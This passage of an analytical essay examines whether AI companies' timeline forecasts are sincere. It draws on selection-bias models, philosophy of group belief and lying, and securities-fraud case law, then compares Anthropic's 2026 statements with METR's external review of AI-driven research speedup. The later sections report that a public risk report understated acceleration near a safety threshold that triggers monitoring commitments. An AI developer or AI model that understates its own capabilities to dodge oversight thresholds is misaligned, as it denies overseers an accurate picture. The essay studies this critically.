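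The funded researchers could honestly say that money hadn't changed their views. Joel Morganroth, one of the most prominent, had recommended the same methods before he worked with the industry. Many industry-funded researchers also helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

Holman and Bruner then built a model in which money can't corrupt anyone. Twenty researchers test whether a drug works better than no treatment. The drug succeeds 45% of the time, and no treatment succeeds 50%. The researchers' methods differ, and some make the drug look better than it is. Each researcher runs 50 to 100 trials a round, and a company pays for 20 more if a researcher's method gives the drug a success rate above 48%. Now and then a researcher leaves, and the replacement is most likely to learn the methods of a productive colleague.

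Even this modest funding made the researchers significantly less likely to settle on the better option, unless they all used the same method to begin with. A public agency that funded the most productive researchers made matters worse, because company money had helped make them productive. The agency helped only when it ignored company-funded work in deciding whom to support.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that no real company could know in advance how often each researcher's method would favour its product. In their model, the company had to learn this from experience, but could still lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. Awarding independent grants at random seemed to counteract the company's influence.

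### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

In both models, honest people reach different conclusions and a company can choose among them. AI companies can do this because they decide which employees appear at their events and whose essays go on their websites. Opinions about automated research also differ within a company, which gives it a range of views to choose from. A member of the public who hears only from official speakers is like a policymaker who consults very few scientists.

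Some selection may happen before anyone joins a company. The research group AI Impacts argues in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to enter the field. In the predictions the group examined, the median AGI researcher was about two decades more optimistic than the median AI researcher outside that specialty. AI Impacts acknowledges that the specialists might know more. But if optimism draws people in, the six-year figure in the invented laboratory could accurately summarize staff opinion and still be too early.

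Neither model is evidence that AI companies choose speakers based on their forecasts. Amodei and Clark co-founded Anthropic and presumably speak for it because of their positions, not because the company looked for the staff with the earliest forecasts. Unlike the tobacco industry, the companies also haven't always pushed in one direction. Altman once asked people to cut their expectations a hundredfold, and Anthropic's June statement was more cautious than Clark had been a month earlier.

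Forecasts also differ from experiments. Each new study in the tobacco model adds new evidence, so someone who sees all the results will probably find the truth. Colleagues in a laboratory see the same results and discuss them, so 1,000 of their forecasts may contain little more information than a few dozen. The employees a company puts forward may also be the best informed. If the invented laboratory's fastest tenth are the people building its automated researcher, their forecasts might deserve extra weight, unless they are also the most prone to wishful thinking about it.

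The comparison with drug research needs still more evidence. Someone would have to show that a company gives computing power or promotions to people whose forecasting methods produce early dates, and that newcomers learn from them. This could easily happen in a business that depends on rapid progress, and if it does, there is little to prevent it. Beyermann argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* that the rules for bringing drugs to market limit the industry's influence on research by limiting the variety of methods, but no regulator sets the methods for forecasting AI.

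### Selection by journalists and social media

Defenders of the companies can object that early forecasts would get most of the attention anyway, because journalists and social media users pass on whatever is most striking. This is probably largely true. In 2015, AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gave several reasons why people would hear more about early forecasts even if no company wanted them to. For example, people are more likely to state beliefs they think others don't share. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years is also likely to be more concerned about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and so will talk about it more.

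People who collect forecasts can add to the problem. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made a bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. One collection of AI predictions counted Kurzweil's yes as a prediction but not Kapor's no. *Timelines to Transformative AI*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, started with a list of well-known people, many of whom had made no recent prediction. Its compiler suspected that this method favoured people who expected AI soon, so he or she also sought out the views of the economist Robin Hanson.

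Selective publication should distort surveys less, since people usually agree to take part before they see the questions. When AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar groups, the survey dates were up to about two decades later. It concluded that publication bias probably made the median date in public statements less than a decade too early. The comparison was rough, and many forecasters at the time were thinking in decades. Even a three-year error would matter much more for a forecast of 2028 than for theirs.

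Journalists can also mislead people while trying to be fair. In another version of the tobacco model, Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist picked two results at random. When the journalist reported only surprising results, policymakers sometimes accepted the wrong theory. Weatherall and colleagues considered this finding ambiguous because it depended so much on the size of the studies.

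The objection therefore matters for deciding whom to blame, but the public is no better informed. If the invented laboratory offered interviews with randomly chosen employees and editors used only the tenth with the fastest forecasts, listeners would still hear "1.6 years".

Comparing press coverage with a company's own website can help separate the two causes, since no outside editor chooses what the company publishes there. If the forecasts on the website are also much earlier than those of the company's staff, the media can't be the only reason. A company that knows what editors are likely to pick can also make the range of its staff's forecasts easy to quote. The invented laboratory could say in one sentence that its middle forecast is six years and that half of its staff expect automated research between 3.5 and 10 years from now.

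## What it means for a company to believe what it says

The invented laboratory could stop choosing among its employees and publish a single forecast in its own name. Anyone judging whether that forecast was sincere would then have to decide what it means for a company to believe something.

People often talk as if companies had beliefs. Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher at Northwestern University, begins her 2021 book with the claim that Philip Morris lied about the safety of cigarettes. A liar has to believe that what she says is false. Lackey therefore thinks that if Philip Morris did lie, we have to accept that groups have beliefs, as Dunn explains in his review, *The Epistemology of Groups*. Philosophers disagree about what a group belief consists of, and a company that is sincere according to some of their theories would be lying according to others.

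### Counting what the members believe

On the simplest theory, the summative view, a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members do. This makes a company's sincerity easy to test. If it announces that it expects an automated researcher by 2028, someone can survey the staff to see whether most of them expect one by then.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected to the summative view with an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* recounts. Every member of a philosophy department thinks that eating meat is immoral, but nobody says so because they fear the response. It seems wrong to say that the department believes eating meat is immoral. Similarly, if all the engineers at a laboratory privately expected progress to stall but none dared to say so, the summative view would imply that the company believed progress would stall.

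A defender of the summative view can add that the members must also know what the others think. Gilbert replied by imagining a food committee and a library committee with the same members, who all know that they all think the college serves too much starch. The food committee may have adopted this opinion, but the library committee has never considered it. The members' individual beliefs can't explain this difference, because both committees have the same members.

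### Joint commitment

Gilbert (1987), in *Modelling collective belief*, proposed that a group believes what its members jointly accept. She later explained this as a joint commitment to believe something as a body. Members openly show they are ready to let the view stand as the group's, and none of them can then withdraw alone. If one of them contradicts it in public without warning, the others can fairly complain. Members don't have to believe the view themselves. On this account, a company would believe a forecast of 2028 if its leaders had jointly committed it to that forecast, even if several of them privately expected 2035.

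Lackey's main objection is that people can decide what to accept but not what to believe. In her version of the tobacco case, the directors all know that smoking is addictive and harmful, but for financial reasons they agree that the company's official position is that it is neither. Lackey argues that, on Gilbert's account, the company believes its own advertising and so isn't lying. In an abstract for the *94th Joint Session of the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society*, she concluded that any theory that lets members choose what their group believes will mistake typical group lies for beliefs.

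Gilbert could answer that the directors committed themselves only to saying that smoking is safe. To believe it as a body, they would also have to rely on it when deciding, for example, how much to set aside for lawsuits. Kocourek gives behaviour even more importance. He applies the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional strategy", which ascribes to something whatever beliefs would best explain and predict what it does. If a laboratory forecasts automated research within two years but signs a ten-year lease on offices for 3,000 more researchers, the forecast probably isn't guiding its decisions.

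Behaviour is usually consistent with more than one belief, though. A laboratory might spend billions on chips because it was sure that AI would soon improve itself, or because it thought there was a 20% chance of this and thought it too risky to be unprepared.

### A forecast that no employee holds

Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can be an agent in its own right if it forms beliefs and goals and acts on them. They thought its beliefs depended on its members' beliefs but didn't have to match them on any particular question. The two can differ when members vote on connected questions.

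Suppose a laboratory asks three senior employees whether AI will be improving itself without human help by 2028. They agree that it will if AI can run experiments, has enough computing power and can choose research directions, and that it won't if any of these conditions fails. The engineer doubts that AI can run experiments reliably, the chip buyer expects a shortage, and the head of research doubts that AI can choose directions.

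| | AI can run experiments | Computing power won't be the limit | AI can choose research directions | Self-improving AI by 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chip buyer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Head of research | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (0–3) |

If the laboratory votes on each condition and then draws the conclusion, it will forecast self-improving AI by 2028. All three employees think the forecast is wrong, yet none of them has voted dishonestly or reasoned badly. In a larger group of ten people voting on ten conditions, every condition could pass by nine votes to one even though all ten people rejected the forecast.

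List and Pettit proved in 2002 that a voting procedure will sometimes leave a group with incomplete or contradictory beliefs if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, gives members an equal say and treats every proposition alike. The laboratory can avoid contradicting itself by voting only on the forecast, but then it can't explain why it rejects the forecast, since a majority accepts each condition. If it votes only on the conditions, it has reasons for a forecast that nobody accepts.

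Using probabilities doesn't remove the problem. Suppose each employee gives a 90% chance to each of the two conditions she accepts and 20% to the one she doubts, and treats them as independent. Each then gives the forecast a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 16%, chance of coming true. But the average probability for each condition is 67%, and multiplying the three averages gives 30%, nearly twice any employee's estimate.

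The same procedure can also understate what the staff think. If one employee gives every condition 90% and the other two give every condition 20%, their own forecasts are 73%, 1% and 1%, which average 25%. Averaging the probabilities for each condition and then multiplying the averages gives only 8%.

The main objection to treating such results as beliefs is that they depend on how someone divided the question. Suppose the laboratory had combined running experiments and choosing directions into a single condition, that AI can do the research. The engineer and the head of research would both have rejected it, and the laboratory would have concluded that self-improving AI won't arrive by 2028, even though no employee had changed their mind. Whoever writes the list of questions may be able to choose the company's belief, much as Lackey's tobacco directors chose their company's.

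Averaging forecasts, like voting on them, can lead a company to publish a date that nobody gave. If three forecasters expect automated research in 2028, 2030 and 2044, their average is 2034. This may well be a better estimate than any of the three, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. But a reader who sees "we expect automated research in 2034" will probably think that people at the company expect it then. The company could prevent this by saying that the date is an average and giving the range.

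### Lackey's account of belief, lies and bullshit

On Lackey's account, a group believes something when a significant share of its operative members believe it and their reasons don't seriously conflict when put together. Operative members are the people whose roles give them a say in the matter, so a company's head of research counts but its receptionist doesn't. Suppose half of a company's leaders expect automated research by 2028 because they think chips will be plentiful, and the other half expect it because they think a shortage will force researchers to find methods that need fewer chips. Lackey would deny that the company believes the forecast, because its leaders' reasons contradict each other.

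Lackey's account and List and Pettit's lead to opposite conclusions about the three employees. If the laboratory bases its forecast on the votes on each condition, List and Pettit could say that it believes the forecast. On Lackey's account, it believes the forecast is false, because all three employees reject it and their reasons are compatible, since AI could be bad at both experiments and choosing directions while chips were also scarce. Lackey's account is a better test of sincerity, because a listener who hears "we expect" assumes that somebody expects it. The laboratory could still publish the result honestly by explaining how the employees voted.

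According to Lackey, a group lies when it states something it believes is false in order to deceive. She thinks groups can also bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, and gives the example of BP after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Critics said the chemicals the company was spraying to disperse the oil were toxic. In her telling, BP's executives agreed on the position that the chemicals were safe and announced it to protect the company's money and reputation, without caring whether it was true. They weren't lying, because they hadn't concluded the chemicals were dangerous.

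Hyska (2023) worries in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* that Lackey's account may let groups escape the charge of lying. For example, a company might give control of its forecasts to employees who already believe them and move the doubters to other work. The operative members would then be sincere, and so, on Lackey's account, would the company, even though it had arranged that result. The account is also vague about how many operative members make up a significant share, which matters in a company whose leaders are evenly split.

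To lie about a forecast, a company also has to state it. Lackey thinks groups usually do this through a spokesperson with the authority to speak for them, and that a group can assert something that no individual asserts. A press officer who privately doubts the official forecast can therefore state it sincerely on the company's behalf. Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, objects that Lackey's account of assertion can't distinguish what a group states from what it only implies, or lying from misleading. On his account, what a group asserts depends on what it commits itself to. If a company announces that AI could design its own successor by 2028, it explicitly commits itself only to the possibility. Readers who infer a prediction may have been misled, but the company hasn't lied to them.

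### How several editors can change a forecast

A real company statement may have many contributors who never meet, whereas philosophers' examples usually involve a few people in a room who agree on a position. Christensen, Kärreman and Rasche (2019), in *Bullshit and Organization Studies*, note that managers often rely on public relations and marketing professionals when they talk about the future. The legal scholar William Fisher found that companies divide up their work so differently that you often can't tell from a person's title what she drafted or approved. These observations are about companies in general. The idea that AI companies' forecasts change in the following way is conjecture, and both examples are invented.

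A researcher writes, "If present trends continue, there is a 40% chance that AI will run most of our experiments by 2028." A policy adviser thinks the condition is too obvious to state and the percentage will confuse legislators, so she writes, "AI may well run most of our experiments by 2028." A communications officer assumes that research consists of running experiments and changes the sentence to "AI may well be doing our research by 2028." The researcher sees the new version in a long document and doesn't object, because "may well" is roughly what he meant.

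Each of them believes the sentence as they understand it. But a reader will now think AI may soon choose what to study, which the researcher never claimed, and will not learn that the forecast depends on a trend.

Editing can weaken a forecast just as easily. Suppose another researcher writes that AI will probably run most of the laboratory's experiments by 2028, meaning a 70% chance. A lawyer knows from *Omnicare* that a specific opinion can imply a thorough investigation, so he changes the sentence to "AI could run many of our experiments in the coming years." Nobody at the laboratory disbelieves the new sentence, but it no longer gives the date or conveys the 70% chance, and legislators who read it may decide that they have plenty of time. Similar editing might explain why Clark's published statement in June was weaker than what he said in May, but that is a guess.

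More editors can also improve a statement. If the lawyer had asked what the 70% was based on, the researcher might have found a mistake or added a useful caveat. A statement is most likely to get worse when each editor checks only whether she could defend the new sentence and nobody compares it with the original.

### Why employees let empty talk pass

Research on organisations suggests why employees might not object to an inflated forecast. In *Playing the Bullshit Game*, André Spicer (2020) of City, University of London, treats bullshitting as a social practice and argues that employees take part in it to join a community of speakers, get things done there and reinforce their identity. A new engineer might start talking about "closing the loop" because everyone on her team does, before she has thought about what it would involve.

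Christensen and colleagues agree with Cohen that honest people can pass on bullshit without realising it, because their job requires a certain way of talking or because they can't find better words. They think strategy is especially prone to it, since managers have to inspire confidence while describing a future they don't fully understand. Their example is the brewer Carlsberg, which set out to reduce irresponsible drinking to zero. A manager who admitted that the company had chosen this goal without fully understanding the problem might seem more credible, but would risk discouraging staff and investors.

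Describing what a company hopes to become can be useful, because it gives employees and campaigners something to hold the company to. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 partly serves this purpose, and its date makes it easier to check than most corporate visions. But Christensen and colleagues point out that people often disagree about whether such a statement is an aspiration or "bullshit".

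They list several reasons why people who recognise bullshit don't challenge it. The subject may not matter to their work, they may respect the speaker, or they may not know whether their colleagues have noticed. Objecting also means discussing the matter seriously. A prominent slogan at the Copenhagen Business School, where Christensen and Rasche worked, read "where University means Business". Faculty rarely if ever used it to describe their workplace, and when someone mentioned it they tended to smile knowingly and change the subject.

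This is a theoretical essay with a few anecdotes, and it acknowledges that how employees receive such talk needs empirical study. But it gives a reason not to take staff silence at an AI company as agreement with the company's forecasts.

Routine language can also affect decisions. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. She found that engineers and managers had become so used to phrases such as "acceptable risk" that the words no longer signalled danger. She rejected the explanation that amoral managers had deliberately broken the rules.

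### Whether a company can be indifferent when its employees are not

BP's executives, as Lackey describes them, were themselves indifferent to the truth. Less obviously, a company can be indifferent to the truth because of how it chooses its forecasts, even if everyone who works there cares about it.

Suppose a press officer asks forty researchers whether they expect automated research within two years. If any of them does, the company adopts that forecast. The researchers answer honestly, and the press officer trusts them and would drop a forecast if its author changed his mind. Each researcher has a 50% chance of making this forecast if the evidence supports it, and a 10% chance if it doesn't.

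One researcher's forecast is then fairly good evidence, because he is five times as likely to make it when the evidence supports it as when it doesn't. If the researchers form their opinions independently, the company's forecast is almost no evidence, because the press officer is practically certain to find a believer when the evidence supports the forecast and has a 98.5% chance of finding one when it doesn't (1 − 0.9^40). If the forty share so much evidence that they amount to only five independent opinions, those chances are 97% and 41%, and the company's forecast is some evidence, though still much weaker than one researcher's.

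If the company has forty independent opinions, it fails a version of Stokke and Fallis's test, because it would almost certainly have published the forecast for the same reason even if the evidence had been against it. None of its employees fails the test, so in this sense a company can be indifferent to the truth even when its staff are not.

Anyone who thinks a company's attitudes must be those of its leading members, as Lackey does in the case of belief, will reject this conclusion. On this view the company has a bad procedure, and procedures don't have attitudes. The disagreement matters less once somebody in charge understands the procedure. If the chief executive learns that it would produce an early forecast almost regardless of the evidence, and keeps it because investors like early forecasts, at least one person at the company is indifferent to whether the forecast is true.

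### Whose state of mind counts in court

American courts face the same problem when investors accuse a company of fraud. The investors have to show scienter, meaning that the defendant intended to deceive or was reckless about the danger of misleading people. A company has no mind of its own, so judges need a rule for deciding whose mind to examine.

In 2004 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a suit by investors who claimed that INSpire, which supplied software to insurance companies, had praised products it knew had critical flaws. Garwood (2004), in *Southland Securities Corporation v. Inspire Insurance Solutions Inc*, wrote that a court should look to the officials who made, ordered or approved a statement, or who supplied information or wording for it. The court should not pool what all the employees knew. He also refused to presume that senior officers were responsible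 for an unsigned document just because of their titles.

Under this rule, a company doesn't commit fraud if its head of marketing sincerely writes that its AI runs experiments reliably, even if an engineer who had no part in the statement knows it doesn't. The engineer's knowledge would count if he had supplied the claim.

The Seventh Circuit took up the question four years later in a case about Tellabs, which made equipment for fibre-optic networks. The company had said that its main product, the TITAN 5500, was "still going strong", although its largest customer had just halved its orders. According to the investors, Tellabs was shipping customers tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment they hadn't asked for, and had to lease extra storage for what they returned. It had announced that the successor product was "available now", but didn't ship any in the following six months.

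Posner (2008), in *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Incorporated*, quoted Garwood's rule with approval. He imagined a clerk who accidentally overstates a company's earnings and executives who repeat the figure in good faith. Even if the executives were careless not to notice the error, Posner thought the company would not have intended to deceive anyone, and he declined to attribute to it "a state of mind that none of its employees had". He accepted that a group can have a collective intent, as a panel of judges does when they all agree on a decision, but he thought work in a company passes through so many levels that a false statement can emerge without anyone intending it.

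But Posner also thought investors could sometimes show that a company had lied without naming the liar. Suppose General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in 2006, when it had sold none. Such a dramatic announcement would have needed approval from officials who knew the business well enough to know it was false. Posner found it very hard to believe that nobody responsible for Tellabs's statements knew the truth about its two most important products, so he let the case continue.

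This departs less from *Southland* than it may seem. Posner still required at least one guilty official, though he let investors infer that such a person existed. Neither court would hold a company liable for fraud merely because different employees knew facts that together would have exposed a falsehood.

In the example of the invented laboratory's vote, much can depend on who approves the statement. If a press officer combines the three votes and sincerely publishes the result, nobody behind the statement has tried to deceive anyone. If the engineer approves it as the laboratory's own expectation, he is endorsing a forecast he thinks is wrong, and his state of mind can count as the company's. The law is more lenient if he has no opinion and doesn't care. As Posner noted, indifference to the danger that a prediction is false isn't enough for liability when the 1995 securities act covers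 the prediction. A forecaster who fits Frankfurt's description could therefore escape liability for a prediction that would expose a liar to it.

Courts have since disagreed about how far to take Posner's inference. In 2020 the Second Circuit limited it to "exceedingly rare instances", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Second Circuit Opinion on Corporate Scienter in Securities Fraud Class Actions* (2020). The Sixth Circuit had adopted its own standard in an earlier, 2014 ruling about Omnicare, the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reported. That standard also covers senior managers and directors who knowingly tolerate a false statement after its release, which could matter for a forecast that stays on a website after its authors have abandoned it. The law firm Goodwin (2026) described a more recent case in which the court required "a single corporate official"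 to have had the guilty state of mind.

In a 1985 decision about Warner Communications, which Garwood cited in a footnote for comparison, the judge thought investors might instead succeed by showing that management had recklessly failed to set up a procedure for giving the market correct information. This approach comes closest to covering the press officer and her forty researchers, since the fault there lies in how the company chooses what to publish.

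An executive's honest optimism can still defeat a claim of fraud. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit against Elanco, an animal health company whose investors said it had hidden weak demand by pushing extra stock onto distributors. A&O Shearman's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Putative Class Action* (2026) reports that the judges found an intent to deceive plausible but thought it more likely that the executives had "a realistic hope" that their sales programme was working. Elanco's distributors weren't returning its products at unusual rates, whereas Tellabs had needed extra storage for its returns.

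## Company statements compared with staff views and internal evidence

Outsiders seldom learn what an AI company's employees expect, or see the data behind those expectations. But in 2026 enough information about Anthropic became public to compare its official statements with its leaders' own probability estimates, METR's measurements and employees' survey answers. Some statements were bolder than the evidence, and others were more cautious.

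### A forecast for early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House in its recommendations for a national AI plan that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work through complex tasks on their own, for weeks if necessary. Five months earlier, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei had named 2026 only as an early possibility. The date the company gave as its expectation was roughly the early end of his range.

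Ryan Greenblatt examined this forecast in November 2025 and thought it was unlikely to come true. As far as he knew, Anthropic was the only AI company with an official forecast of this kind. He sketched what AI would need to be able to do at various points in 2026 if the company was right, which let people notice early if progress was falling behind. He also noted that most of Anthropic's employees might not share the official view. Jack Clark did seem to share it, writing in September 2025 that such a system was still on track to be buildable by the end of 2026.

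By May 2026 Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, put the chance that AI could build its own successor without human help at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028. Anthropic's only formal forecast was of a closely related event, the arrival by early 2027 of powerful AI, which would have a prizewinner's ability in computer science and be able to work alone for weeks. Such a system could presumably do the research needed to build a better one. If so, powerful AI by early 2027 can't be more likely than AI that can build its successor by 2027, and Clark should have given the company's forecast at most a 30% chance of coming true. He could avoid this conclusion by arguing that building a successor takes something more, such as a talent, which even brilliant scientists often lack, for choosing research directions.

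In December 2026 the forecast still has a few months to run, but it will probably fail. AI has come closer to the intellectual part of Anthropic's description than to the part about working alone. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI recently helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. But Anthropic's staff told METR this autumn that AI was speeding up their research mainly by assisting them, not by making fully autonomous contributions. If powerful AI arrives in 2028, Anthropic will have been wrong by about a year, less than anyone who expected it in the 2040s.

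### A staff survey in the February risk report

In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its own models. One section argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The company relied partly on a survey of employees who used Opus 4.6. Here it had a reason to show the limits of its AI, the opposite of the motive critics usually suspect.

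METR reviewed the section in May and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the argument. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

In a hypothetical survey, a company asks 15 researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague. Fourteen say no and one leaves the question blank, but the company reports 15 noes. If the 15 were a random sample and had all said no, a reader could be 95% confident that no more than 18% of the whole staff would say yes. With the correct count of 14, the limit is 19%. The miscount matters less than the small sample, which leaves room for nearly a fifth of the staff to disagree. The miscount is more important as a sign of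 how carefully the company checked its evidence than for its effect on the result.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By the time of its review, its own tests of Opus 4.6 had suggested that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them. So Anthropic had reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which accounts for corrections Anthropic was expected to make, kept the criticism that the company had overlooked the important possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially long before it automated all of it.

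### Three statements about the pace of progress

On 12 September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and he called on the industry to slow down. Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, the company said it had not found a sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI. On 5 November METR published the results of eleven weeks of work inside the company and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Someone who read only the headlines might think that Amodei had exaggerated or that the system card had understated the change.

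According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Anthropic gave METR unusual access, sharing test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, headcounts and its own staff surveys. The consultant Markus Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

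The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In a passage quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

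The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other reasonable analyses, which gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Many of these assume different distributions of task difficulty, and Brinsa reports that most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

The measured speed-up also depends on the earlier period used for comparison, and METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If a normal rate for a company like Anthropic would have been 13 points a year, the recent progress was only about 1.5 times as fast as normal.

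METR therefore considered all the evidence it had seen, not just the index. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that the speedup did not come from faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models.

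### Whether the three statements are compatible

The system card was about progress attributable to AI, while METR's factor of two covers progress from every cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7, a large increase but not a doubling. The table gives this figure for other totals and other guesses about AI's share.

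| Total rate compared with before | If AI caused 60% of the increase | If AI caused 80% | If AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

The system card is only just consistent with METR's best guesses. If AI's share was 80%, a total of 2.25 would mean AI alone had doubled the rate, and 2.25 is well inside METR's interval.

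METR called the guess of 80% substantially uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Amodei gave no number for "drastically", so a measurement can't strictly contradict him, though the word would have been hard to defend if the new rate were only 1.1 times the old one. A factor of two is enough to justify it. The timing fits less well, because METR dated the change to October 2025 and Amodei dated it to about the summer of 2026. But METR also mentioned evidence that some growth rates had recently increased again. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR also studied three unreleased models, which finished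 training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Amodei could have been describing at least one system that nobody outside the company had seen.

People who followed only Anthropic's public releases had less reason to believe him. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through METR's assessment on his blog, thought these people could have argued that capability jumped once in the spring, when Mythos Preview appeared, and that the rate of progress did not otherwise change. The newest internal models make this explanation much less plausible. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that they are also the reason METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic gave in the system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5.

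The three statements are therefore compatible, but the public could not have known that in September. A reader of the essay and the system card would have had to guess whether Amodei was stating the evidence strongly or claiming more than it supported.

METR's staff had thought a marked acceleration was unlikely, because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress had depended on ever more computing power. Mowshowitz adds that Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. If METR is right, the company's leaders described the direction and rough size of the change better than these careful outsiders, though the leaders also had data the outsiders lacked.

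### Employees who feel twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure than anyone else. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about twelve times as productive on average in October. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that figure with Claude Mythos 5.

METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People voted by adding an emoji to a message, which takes little thought. They also judged their own work, and an employee who finishes her own tasks faster may still have to wait for everyone else.

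Even if the figure of twelve was accurate, research as a whole could have sped up much less. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 50 writing code and analysing results and 50 waiting for training runs that AI can't shorten. If AI makes the researchers twelve times as fast, their half of the work takes about 4 days and the project takes 54, a speedup of 1.85 times. If it makes them six times as fast, the project takes 58 days. Employees who went from six to twelve times as fast since the summer could truthfully report that their productivity had doubled, even though their projects were finishing only four days sooner.

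This example leaves out an important benefit. One researcher told METR that setting up a single experiment could once take a day or two, so people left some ideas untested, and that with AI they now tested far more of them. If most of these extra experiments fail, an employee may feel enormously productive while the models improve no faster than before. But a single good idea that someone would otherwise have skipped could be worth months of work.

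The polls and METR's estimate measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean the staff were exaggerating. But it shows how a company could mislead people with sincere answers from its own employees. Anthropic could have announced, for example, that its researchers were working twelve times as fast. It seems to have made no such claim, and the public learned about the October polls from METR, which warned against taking the number seriously.

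Kwa's July estimate, based on how much code the staff produced, was that AI had made each researcher somewhat more than twice as productive. This is closer to METR's figure for the whole company than to the results of the emoji polls. Outsiders who want to know how much faster a company is moving should probably give more weight to what its employees produce than to how fast they feel they work.

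### What Anthropic left out of its August report

Anthropic published another risk report in August. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR was also able to read a private version. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in that version was just below two, and it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR worked through the private figures and found that a leading indicator pointed to a speedup of 1.97 times.

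METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR thought readers would have learned more from a figure of about two than from the assurance that it was below two.

Anthropic's published sentence was probably honest. If the company's best guess was slightly below two, and it suspected that even this was too high, "not yet" fairly stated its belief. But readers would reasonably assume that the company had grounds for ruling out a factor of two. Some would have imagined 1.3 or 1.5, and none could have known that Anthropic thought it might already have passed two. This is a clear case of selective disclosure, and it made progress look slower.

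Rodriguez explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup, when its AI accelerates research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then the company plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development. If Anthropic said it might have crossed the threshold, it would have to explain whether it had taken those steps. It therefore had a reason to prefer a figure below two in August, even if seeming to advance quickly might have benefited it in other ways.

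There is no evidence that this was why the company left out the doubt. It may have thought the estimate was too uncertain to publish, or wanted to keep rivals from learning how fast it was moving. If it had wanted to hide the acceleration altogether, it probably would not have given METR the private version.

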